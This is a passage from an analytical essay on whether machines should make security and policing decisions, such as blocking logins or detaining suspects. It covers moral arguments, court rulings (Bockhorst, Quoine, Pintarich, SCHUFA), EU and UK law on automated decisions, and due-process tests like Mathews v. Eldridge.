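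Huq does take one version of the complaint seriously, and illustrates it with a laptop whose screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. A friend who sees the screen believes it is blue because of its actual colour, while the absent owner, who knows only the odds, would believe it was blue whatever it showed. Similarly, a company might dismiss everyone with a certain pattern of downloads because 90% of employees with that pattern are stealing data. An honest employee with the pattern would lose her job just as a thief would, so the policy gives her no reason to stay honest.

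Huq accepts that this counts against using statistics alone to establish what somebody did, but not against using them to predict what somebody will do. He adds that deterrence is the state's interest, so the individual has no complaint. That seems wrong, because the honest employee can complain that she could not have protected herself by refraining from anything. A traveller whom officers detain on a prediction can make much the same complaint.

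Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three factors an agency could check when deciding whether a rule respects people who don't fit it: how far the rule is individualised, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it may do. These factors apply equally to a police officer working from a mental profile. The dignity argument is therefore an objection to detaining people solely because they resemble a profile, whether an officer or an algorithm makes the match.

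### Judges who could stand trial, and mercy

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that people who judge others in a democracy should themselves be exposed to judgement, because equals govern one another. A juror who votes to convict today, for example, could be a defendant next year. A machine can't go to prison, so they conclude that it shouldn't decide who does, even if it outperforms every human judge.

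Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends in another way. For example, a law could send ministers and police chiefs through the same automatic gates as everybody else, so that whoever approves the threshold also lives with it. (Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes AI judges on a different ground. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), the objection is that a system can predict a good judge's ruling from patterns in legal texts without using the reasons that would make the ruling valid.)

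Role reversal also fits some security decisions better than others. A police officer can be arrested, but an American border officer can't be refused entry to the United States as a foreigner. If role reversal were essential, human border officers would also be unfit to decide whether foreigners may enter.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that someone who could have been in the defendant's place is more likely to show him mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, explains that justice is what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules can't fully explain it. A program that releases every first offender is therefore applying a lenient rule rather than showing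 mercy.

Some legal theorists think we would be better off without mercy. *Mercy in Context* quotes Jeffrie Murphy, who called it "a vice", and Dan Markel, who argued that it is unfair to victims and offenders alike. An officer who lets a boy go because the boy reminds him of his son will probably not do the same for a boy who doesn't. A man whom a face search has wrongly picked out needs somebody to correct the mistake rather than show him mercy.

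Discretion is easier to defend than mercy because it includes noticing what the rule-makers didn't foresee, such as a wanted man driving his mother to hospital. An agency can keep this discretion without giving officers the whole decision by letting them release people the network flags but not detain people it clears. The leniency would still be uneven, so the agency would have to monitor who benefits.

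### When nobody is to blame

In 1972 Weizenbaum had already complained, in a line that Berry quotes, that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says". Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004, turned the complaint into an argument and named neural networks among the causes:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
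2. Nobody can fully predict a machine that goes on learning, because its behaviour no longer follows from instructions that somebody wrote.
3. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly blame.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up these machines, which leaves society with the gap in responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, treated the same gap as a reason not to use them, at least as weapons. He considered blaming the designer, the commanding officer or the robot itself for what would normally be a war crime, and found none of these options satisfactory. He argued that deploying such weapons would be unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

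*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) reports that no proposed solution has won much agreement.

The deflationists have a good case for most security systems, because blame doesn't require predicting each result. Someone who knows his dog is vicious is to blame when it bites a child, even if he couldn't predict which child. Similarly, a police chief who sets a threshold after reading that the system flags one innocent person in a hundred knows that it will flag some innocent people, even without knowing who they are. Moor made a similar point when he wrote that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how anyone has shown that the computer is competent and why it is better to use it. This argument doesn't cover harm that careful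 testing couldn't have revealed, but human officers also make blameless mistakes.

A more practical danger is that responsibility may spread over so many parties that it has little force, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns. Australia's Robodebt scheme is an example. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The scheme mostly worked by averaging people's annual income, which is simple arithmetic with predictable errors, so machine learning can't have caused this gap in accountability. The organisation caused it, and an organisation can prevent such a gap by naming someone beforehand who has the power to change the threshold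 or switch the system off.

### The case for handing over

Suppose officers wrongly detain 30 innocent people a year and a network would wrongly detain 20. Anyone who prefers the officers has to justify the ten extra detentions to the people detained. Moor went further, arguing that if computers drove more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them, there would be a persuasive moral case for forbidding people to override them. On this reasoning, a human reviewer who makes results worse should not be kept.

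The argument assumes that the number of decisions stays the same. If police stop 1,000 drivers a month and 20 are stopped by mistake, the error rate is 2%. A network might halve that rate but make choosing drivers so easy that police stop 10,000 a month, 100 of them by mistake. Huq acknowledges that automation makes state power easier to use. He suggests that keeping a person involved might be justified for lethal drones if it kept their use down without seriously harming the war effort.

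A second advantage is consistency. Similar cases should be treated alike, and a network doesn't get tired or hold grudges. But it can learn prejudice from the arrests it trains on, and when the same network judges everyone, nobody has the chance of getting a fairer officer. Engin and colleagues add that each decision can look defensible even when thousands of them together put one group at a disadvantage. A policing system that retrains on its own results may entrench the pattern.

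On the other hand, a bias in one program is easier to find and correct than the biases of 5,000 officers. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr are the best-known defenders of this kind of argument. Engin and colleagues, who oppose them, summarise it as the claim that well-designed systems can be more consistent than the bureaucracies they replace, and easier to inspect and contest. Unlike with a police force, an agency can run last year's 100,000 cases through a network overnight, see whom it would have stopped, change the threshold and run them again.

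Engin and colleagues accept these gains but reply that they improve what a system does but not accountability for it. A test also protects nobody if the agency ignores the result. British police chiefs, for example, raised their face-search threshold after learning of the bias, then reversed the change.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

People choose every network's goal and training data, so in a loose sense all its decisions are human. Huq therefore takes a "right to a human decision" to mean that a person must exercise judgement after the machine has classified someone. He finds no general justification for such a right.

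Huq argues that a right to a human decision can't rest on accuracy, because courts don't promise anyone a correct result, only a process with an acceptable error rate, and machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks that both can do. He argues that it can't rest on the value of taking part either, since most criminal defendants speak through lawyers. To the objection that machines don't give reasons, he replies that the state often doesn't either, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that a network's designers had reasons that they applied in advance. Huq is more worried about concentrated power, but he doubts that individuals can correct it by complaining one at a time.

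Insisting on human judgement can also lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure, went back to relying on human judgement, and found far fewer.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. He leaves open exactly what due process, privacy and equality would add. He also prefers reviewing whole systems to reviewing single cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* uses school grades to explain why. If appeals come mostly from wealthy parents contesting low grades that were correct, and some of them win, appeals produce more errors than they remove.

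The right Huq proposes works better for grades than for arrests. Statisticians call a system calibrated if its probabilities are right, and such a system can still stop mostly innocent people when real threats are rare. Huq uses the word more loosely, but his right has the same limit. It protects people against a flawed system but does little for those whom a good system misjudges. A man held in a cell with a shop receipt that could clear him needs someone to read it that night, and an audit the next year won't help him. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check. The error came to light because one conscientious person looked into it.

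The two rights are compatible, and detention calls for both. Huq also excludes more from automation than his conclusion suggests. He thinks machines are unsuitable where there is too little data, where nobody can define what the system should predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. Yet he treats bail as a suitable use. A machine can predict whether a defendant will return to court, but before a court can use that prediction to decide on detention, someone has to answer the ethical question of how much risk justifies jailing him.

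### What better accuracy would settle

A face-search network that never confused two people would cause no mistaken detentions, and no group would suffer more errors than another. The complaint that innocent people can't protect themselves by behaving well would also lose most of its force.

Weizenbaum's objection would remain even if the technology made no errors, as would the arguments from role reversal and mercy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case on role reversal for this reason, since they expect the claim that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as technology improves. Somebody would also still have to answer for correct results, because a perfect match doesn't show that the police should arrest a man in front of his children over an unpaid fine.

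But these remaining objections concern what the state does to a person once it knows the facts. Much of the work in computer security has little to do with that, so they are a poor reason to keep people checking connection records by hand.

### Five criteria, and two decisions

The arguments suggest five questions to ask before handing over a decision. The first is how severe the harm would be if the decision were wrong, since mercy and role reversal hardly matter when the worst outcome is a second password request. The second is whether someone can reverse the decision, because if so, human judgement can come afterwards. The third is how fast the decision must be made, since waiting for a person does harm only if the threat grows in the meantime. The fourth is how clear the rule is. Moor contrasted picking a winning horse, where a record of results proves competence, with grading essays,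 where we have to examine the reasons. The fifth is whether anyone with real power over the system answers for the result.

Engin and colleagues take a stricter view. They want a human to take part in making any decision that involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or moral judgement that nobody can specify in advance. They argue that authority must lead back to a person whom others can punish or remove, however good the output is. But by their own account, ministers have traditionally answered for every decision made under their authority, including the many they never saw. Coercive power also covers an airport gate that stays shut for two minutes, so severity is better treated as a matter of degree.

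The pressure to defer to these systems does grow as they improve. An agency should therefore always have a person who is accountable for the decision, even if going without one would be faster.

| | Blocking a suspicious login | Detaining a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually an hour's lost work | A night in a cell, perhaps a lost job |
| Reversibility | An administrator restores access in minutes | Police can release him but can't give back the night |
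| Speed | An attack may spread before anyone reads the alarm | Officers can usually check first |
| Clarity of the rule | Did the account's owner log in? | Is the suspicion strong enough, and is an arrest necessary? |
| Who answers | The head of security, who sets the threshold | The arresting officer, and the chief who approved the system |

Software can reasonably block a suspicious login on its own, as long as the user can reach someone who will restore access. If the account belongs to a hospital doctor who needs a patient's records at two in the morning, the system should instead require a second proof of identity, and lock the account only on much stronger evidence.

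In the suspect's case, the network should provide information or at most a recommendation, and the officer should check something the network couldn't, for example by phoning the shop that issued the receipt. There is less time if the suspect is about to board a plane, but an officer still has to be at the gate to stop him and can ask him a question before handcuffing him.

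## What the law lets a machine decide

The moral arguments favour letting software block a suspicious login but keeping people in charge of arrests. A court, however, has to start from statutes and earlier rulings, the subject of the third question from 2010. The most useful precedents concern an insurance computer, a benefits office, a tax letter and a trading program. None involved a neural network, so the limits of these rulings are as important as their results.

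### When a computer's act binds its owner

Alfred Bockhorst, a driver in Kansas, let his car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium to the insurer's local agent and told him about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident, and State Farm's computer automatically reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

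In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst et al* (1972), State Farm argued that it had never knowingly agreed to cover the accident because a computer had unavoidably reinstated the policy. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the company to the policy. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and blamed the staff who had failed to enter the facts.

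The ruling is narrower than that line suggests. Several State Farm employees knew about the accident by 6 October, yet the company posted the reinstatement on 10 October and didn't deny cover until 18 November. The court relied on what those employees knew, so an insurer whose staff knew nothing might have won. The court also assumed that a computer follows only the information and directions of its programmers, which poorly describes a neural network, whose weights no programmer wrote. Still, the case is good authority that what a company's computer does counts as the company's own act, including when its software locks an administrator out of her account.

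It is harder to determine what a company knew when only its software took part in a trade, as in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. This set off a chain of errors in which the platform automatically bought ether for two customers at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software was set to quote 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, when the market was empty. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

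A mistake by one side can undo a contract if the other side knew about it. Nobody at B2C2 had known about these trades in advance, so the majority asked what the programmer had known from the time he wrote the software until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to keep the program running in an empty market, not to exploit other people's errors. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the platform would behave rather than about the terms of the contract, and it therefore upheld the contracts.

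Lord Mance dissented and would have asked what a trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. That was easy to answer, because B2C2's staff saw the trades the next morning and immediately e-mailed Quoine about a "database breakdown". He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". His test is fairer in a case as extreme as this one, but it lets a court undo a bargain between two firms that both chose to trade without a last look at the price.

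The majority's test is useful in security, at least by analogy. If a vendor learns that its detector mistakes backups for theft and leaves it running, a court could later hold that knowledge against the vendor. But the judges limited the test to "deterministic" programs, which always give the same output for the same input and do only what somebody programmed them to do. A neural network can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Once its weights are fixed, the login detector gives the same login the same score every time, but no programmer chose that score.

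The trial judge had left the question of a computer with "a mind of its own" for later cases. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time. For a trained network, it would be more sensible to ask what its owner learnt from testing it than what its programmer was thinking.

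### When a computer's output counts as an official decision

When a statute gives a power to a particular minister or officer, a decision by anyone else may be void. This is a problem for public agencies but mostly not for companies.

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* lets "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible" make any decision that falls to the minister under a list of laws on benefits, child support and war pensions. Parliament has since added newer benefits to the list. The section doesn't require the officer to look at individual cases or to understand the program.

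However, it covers no police or border powers, and it leaves the ordinary rules of public law in place. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, warns that an agency whose system runs without human oversight may be unlawfully fettering its discretion, which means applying a fixed rule where the law requires it to consider the individual case. Other countries have used the same legal device for more sensitive decisions. Australia's Migration Act lets computer programs make certain immigration decisions in the minister's name, and lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if a program malfunctions.

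Without such a statute, a court may ask whether anyone made a decision at all. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart typed some details into a template for bulk letters and didn't read the resulting letter before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by the end of January 2015 and described that sum as including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office then said that he still owed most of the interest.

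In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia ruled two to one against a taxpayer who had relied on a computer-generated letter from the tax office. The majority agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled his whole debt, including interest. But they held that a decision requires both a person reaching a conclusion and an outward act, and the tax officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

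Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought such cases would become common. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines already make so many of them. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practice and whether the outside world would see it as a decision. Otherwise an agency could disown any letter by saying its officer had something else in mind. The bank had also relied on the letter. Campbell (2018), in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*, reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

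Kerr has the better argument, especially for systems that work alone. Suppose the gate stayed shut for the woman with the score of 0.87 without anyone at the border agency considering her case. On the majority's test, the agency has made no decision about her. That might help her, because the agency would have exercised no valid power, or it might leave a court that reviews "decisions" with nothing to review. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of the word for this reason. The majority, however, were asking whether the tax office had already used its power to waive the interest, and they accepted that their definition might not suit every issue. An officer had also taken part throughout, so the case gives little direct guidance on machines that act without one.

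### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

These cases concern whether a computer's output counts, while European data-protection law governs whether an organisation may leave the decision to a computer at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision about her that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. The EU's top court treats this as a ban, so she doesn't have to object first.

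An organisation may automate such a decision under three exceptions, which apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. The preamble mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service among the purposes for which a legislature might authorise automated decisions. Using sensitive data in these decisions, including face data used to identify someone, requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

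Blocking a login for an hour probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but automatically suspending the administrator without pay would be. At the airport, whether the article applies depends mostly on which of the four degrees of delegation is used. A machine that acts alone is plainly covered if it refuses someone entry. A machine that acts unless a supervisor objects is very likely covered too, at least when the supervisor is away. A machine that only informs or recommends is formally outside the article, but whether it is in practice depends on how much the officer actually contributes to the decision.

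Police work has its own law, a 2016 directive that each member state has to turn into national legislation. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises them. Consent isn't an exception, sensibly enough, since a suspect is in a poor position to refuse. The authorising law must at least guarantee the right to human intervention, and police may not use profiling that discriminates on grounds such as race, religion or health. A parliament could therefore authorise a machine to make arrests in principle, if its constitution allowed that. (The United States has no general federal counterpart to either article.)

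### When the score is the decision

Two organisations could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work. One produces the score and says it decides nothing, while the other makes the decision and says a person was involved.

A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a bad score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked the agency what the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the number and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

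The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* ruling. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in this way. Otherwise the woman couldn't have got an explanation, because the agency wouldn't have owed her one and the bank wouldn't have had one to give.

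The ruling still allows scoring, but the scorer needs one of the three exceptions, and the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether German law supplied one. The ruling also rests heavily on the facts the German court reported. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional lawyers, points out that the least clear of the three conditions was whether a score could count as a decision.

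By the logic of the CJEU's ruling, a firm that sells risk scores for travellers or employees can't escape Article 22 merely because a customer's employee takes the final step. The US Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, holds that a tool which only "supports" a decision isn't a principal basis for it. The CJEU looked at what happened after the score arrived, which is a much better test than how the agency describes the tool.

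The legal position is less clear when one agency both produces the score and acts on it. There is no gap between two organisations to close, and the agency can explain everything it knows. The rate at which officers follow the score doesn't resolve this, because a high rate may mean either that they are rubber-stamping or that the system is nearly always right.

### Why the EU's top court barred self-learning passenger screening

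Airlines send booking data on every passenger flying into or out of the EU to a government unit in the country concerned. Under a directive on these passenger name records, the unit may compare the data with databases of wanted people or with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals who are not yet under suspicion. Verfassungsblog (2023) quotes the European Commission's description of these criteria as search terms, drawn from investigations and intelligence, that match passengers to "certain abstract profiles".

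A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive, a decision the digital-rights network EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). But the court read the directive narrowly, holding that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine learning that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

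The court's reasoning is partly about wording, since criteria that change by themselves aren't determined beforehand. The directive also requires a person to check every hit before the unit passes it to the police, and the court reasoned that this check may become pointless if nobody can tell why the program flagged a passenger. The passenger may also lose her right to an effective remedy in court, particularly if she suspects discrimination and has to show it.

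These checks matter because the error rate is high. Human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six people whom the automated screening identified in 2018 and 2019. The judges thought the system could still be suitable for its purpose, but only if the review worked properly. They therefore required national rules on what reviewers should look for, and barred the unit from passing on anyone whom the review gave no reasonable grounds to suspect. The criteria must include evidence in a passenger's favour as well as against her, and mustn't put people of a particular race or religion at a disadvantage, even if the wording is neutral.

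The judgment's wording doesn't ban machine learning from passenger screening altogether, though some lawyers read it that way. If a unit trains a network on past cases, freezes its weights, has a committee approve it and runs it unchanged for a year, the network can't modify itself, so the definition seems to leave it out. But it may be just as opaque as one that learns every night, so the judges' worry about reviewers and remedies applies to it in full. A cautious unit could use the network only to find patterns, and have people turn the useful ones into written criteria that a reviewer can check. It would lose some accuracy, since a short list of rules can't capture everything a network detects.

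In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld, on conditions, a law that let public bodies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The public body must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person concerned, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the public body's control and approval therefore can't be the sole basis of such a decision.

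This condition covers the frozen network better, because an agency that can't explain a fixed network also fails to meet it. The Council also noted that the law bars an agency from relying solely on an algorithm whose workings it can't disclose without revealing a protected secret, such as one concerning public security. So a police force that insists its risk model must stay secret has to let a person decide. But the French ruling applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, while the CJEU's bar on self-learning criteria applies even though a person reviews every hit.

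### Predicting crime from a profile

The EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Its preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, which requires the authorities to judge people on what they have actually done. The honest employee whose pattern of downloads happens to match a thief's has a similar complaint.

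A police force breaks the rule if it ranks a town's residents by their risk of becoming burglars, based on their age, debts and home address. The rule doesn't stop it from using AI to help detectives assess a man whose phone was near three burglaries, because the Act exempts support for a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

The ban is therefore fairly narrow. Predicting which streets burglars will visit is generally outside it, even though the people who live there will meet more police. So is predicting conduct that isn't a crime, such as overstaying a visa in some countries. Because of the word "solely", police might also avoid the ban by adding a fact or two to a profile. A court would have to decide whether those facts affected the prediction, much as the CJEU looked at how banks used SCHUFA's scores.

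### What has loosened

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The old restriction survives mainly for sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful" human involvement, so an agency at least cannot rely on a person who only clicks "accept".

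The Act makes a parallel change for the police, who may also postpone the safeguards when telling a suspect would, for example, obstruct an investigation. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Face recognition remains under the stricter rule because it uses biometric data to identify people. A score based on travel dates and payment methods generally doesn't use such data, so a British agency now has more freedom to act on one automatically. In return, the Act sets out more clearly than Article 22 what a person can demand afterwards. That exchange is reasonable for a blocked payment but poor for detention, because the person has already been held by the time the right takes effect.

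The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, raised concerns about automated welfare decisions and pointed to the Dutch benefits scandal.

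The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, moved away from the idea early on. The Council's presidency circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) in February, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. In June, with the package still under negotiation, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argued from the opposite side that the Council's redraft left too much to regulators who read the GDPR strictly. Unless the EU changes it, Article 22 applies as the CJEU interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

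### National-security exemptions

Many of these limits don't apply to intelligence services. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and the GDPR and the police directive don't cover an intelligence service's own processing for national security. The AI Act exempts military, defence and national-security systems, even if a private company runs them, but the exemption ends when somebody uses a system for another purpose. A police force that uses an intelligence service's program to investigate burglaries has to comply with the Act.

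The UK intelligence services have their own data-protection code, which restricts significant decisions made solely by machine. A service can set the restriction aside when national security requires it. A minister's signed certificate is conclusive evidence of that need, although a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal. In the United States, the White House memorandum on high-impact AI doesn't apply to national-security systems.

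The exemptions have limits. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the CJEU held that EU law still applies when a state orders telephone and internet companies to process their customers' data, whatever the purpose. The court allowed a state to require automated analysis of everybody's connection and location data only while the state faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order, and a person must re-examine each positive result before the state acts against anyone. The European Convention on Human Rights also still binds the intelligence services of the countries that have joined it.

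These limits help less than they might, because one agency can act on the output of another agency's network. An intelligence service could use a self-learning network to choose names for a watch list, and a passenger-screening unit could then compare every booking with that list without using any machine learning itself. In *Ligue des droits humains* the CJEU anticipated part of this problem by requiring objective and non-discriminatory grounds for entering a person in such a database. But a passenger can hardly challenge the grounds if the service keeps them secret.

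### The machine's nature or the stakes

These rules can be sorted by what would change if the border agency replaced its network with a fixed ten-point checklist that a computer adds up. Article 22, Article 11 of the police directive, the *SCHUFA* ruling and the UK's 2025 Act would apply exactly as before, because they depend on the stakes for the person and on whether anybody took a real part in the decision. The CJEU's bar on self-learning criteria would no longer matter, and the French conditions would be easy to meet, because both depend on how the machine works. So does the *Quoine* test, which works only if a programmer determined what the software would do.

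If a high score from a neural network led only to a second passport check, Article 22 would probably not apply, but self-learning passenger criteria would still be unlawful. The AI Act's ban on crime prediction covers only AI systems and only predictions about crime, and it also depends on the evidence behind the prediction. *Bockhorst* and the Social Security Act depend on which people or organisation are behind the computer, rather than on the technology or the stakes. *Pintarich* requires a human mind, so a checklist would fail its test just as a neural network would.

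For a person wrongly refused entry, rules based on the stakes of a decision are more useful than rules based on the type of machine, because a bad checklist can keep her out as effectively as a bad neural network. Rules about the type of machine are justified where a system is too opaque for human review or a court challenge to work. Lawmakers would do better to require directly that decisions be open to review and challenge, as the French ruling nearly does, than to ask whether a system is still learning. A vendor can stop a network from learning with one line of code, but that would not make its decisions any easier to contest.

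## Notice, reasons and a hearing for the person flagged

A 1976 case about disability benefits mostly determines how much of a chance the US government must give a person to contest a machine's decision.

### The *Mathews* test

George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and a strained back. In 1972 a state agency wrote to tell him it had concluded from his medical reports that his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more information. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence, and his payments stopped that summer. He could have asked for a hearing afterwards, but the result would have taken more than a year. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped.

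In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority disagreed and listed three things to weigh:

1. the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose and for how long
2. the risk that the current procedure will take it from her by mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would cost.

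In 1970 the Court had required a prior hearing for people on welfare, but it thought Eldridge had less at stake because disability benefits don't depend on need. Doctors' written reports settle most disability cases, so a hearing would prevent few mistakes, and giving one to everybody would use up money meant for benefits. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

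The majority wrote that courts should judge the risk of error by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so an agency can defend a minimal procedure by showing that its system is usually right. But the Court also held that a person facing a serious loss must get "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it", which a score alone doesn't provide.

### What safeguards would cost and correct at the border

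A foreigner asking to enter the United States for the first time can't rely on this test. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that she gets only the procedure Congress has provided. But in *Landon v. Plasencia* (1982), the Court told a lower court to apply *Mathews* to a permanent resident returning from a short trip. Suppose the woman with the score of 0.87 is a permanent resident, and could lose a home and a job as well as the visit to her father if she is refused.

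Her score has a real American counterpart in the border agency's Automated Targeting System. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the Department of Homeland Security, describes the system largely from the department's own documents. The system compares travellers with law-enforcement and intelligence records to assess who needs extra screening, and also draws on commercial data such as licence-plate sightings. Agents can add "derogatory" records, with photographs, about people they find suspicious. The department typically keeps records for 15 years but can keep them for 75 if the person matches a watch list, so a mistake may stay on file after the traveller has died.

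Suppose the system flags 1,000 permanent residents, 10 of whom are real threats, and the agency adds three safeguards one after another. The figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

| Safeguard | Mistake it corrects | Total cost | Innocent people cleared | Cost per person cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printed list of the records behind the flag, at $2 each | A stranger's trip in her file | $2,000 | 90 of 990 | $22 |
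| A ten-minute interview, at $15 each | A true fact with an innocent explanation, such as a one-way ticket | $13,650 | 540 of 900 | $25 |
| A hearing before a judge, at $2,000 each | An officer who didn't listen or didn't check | $740,000 | 180 of 360 | $4,111 |

The list and the interview cost so little that the agency could hardly justify withholding them, even when the only harm is a missed connection. The hearing makes sense only if a mistake would cost the person more than about $4,100, as losing the right to live in the country surely would. The agency would also have to count any real threats who are wrongly cleared. The list and the interview must come before anyone puts her on a plane, but the hearing can wait a few weeks if she spends them at home.

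The risk of error favours her much more than it favoured Eldridge. About 12% of denials in the disability programme turned out to be wrong, compared with 99% of the flags in this example. An agency that refused everyone it flagged couldn't defend itself by saying that its network rarely flags innocent people.

### Citron's proposal and its critics

Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automated decisions escape two kinds of legal protection. An agency that decides one person's case owes that person notice and a hearing, and an agency that makes a general rule usually has to publish a draft and let the public comment. Programmers who turn a benefits law into software are in effect making general rules, but nobody consults the public, and the people affected never learn what the rules are. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's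 benefits system.

Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind every decision. She wanted hearing officers to be trained about automation bias and to explain how far they had relied on the computer. She also wanted agencies to publish and test their code, and not to automate decisions that call for discretion. She pointed out a weakness in how courts weigh costs under *Mathews*. An expert who charges $50,000 to inspect a program is too expensive for one traveller's case, but if the same fault has affected 1,000 people, the inspection costs $50 per person. Courts that look at one case at a time will therefore tend to refuse the safeguard most likely to find a fault in the software.

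Kroll and colleagues (2017) object in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing code is neither necessary nor sufficient. A reader often can't tell from the code how it will treat a given case, or whether the agency ran that version. They propose that the agency publish a kind of cryptographic seal on its rule beforehand. The agency could then prove that it used the same rule for everybody without revealing the rule. This would stop an agency from quietly changing its rule for people it dislikes, but it wouldn't show whether the rule was any good.

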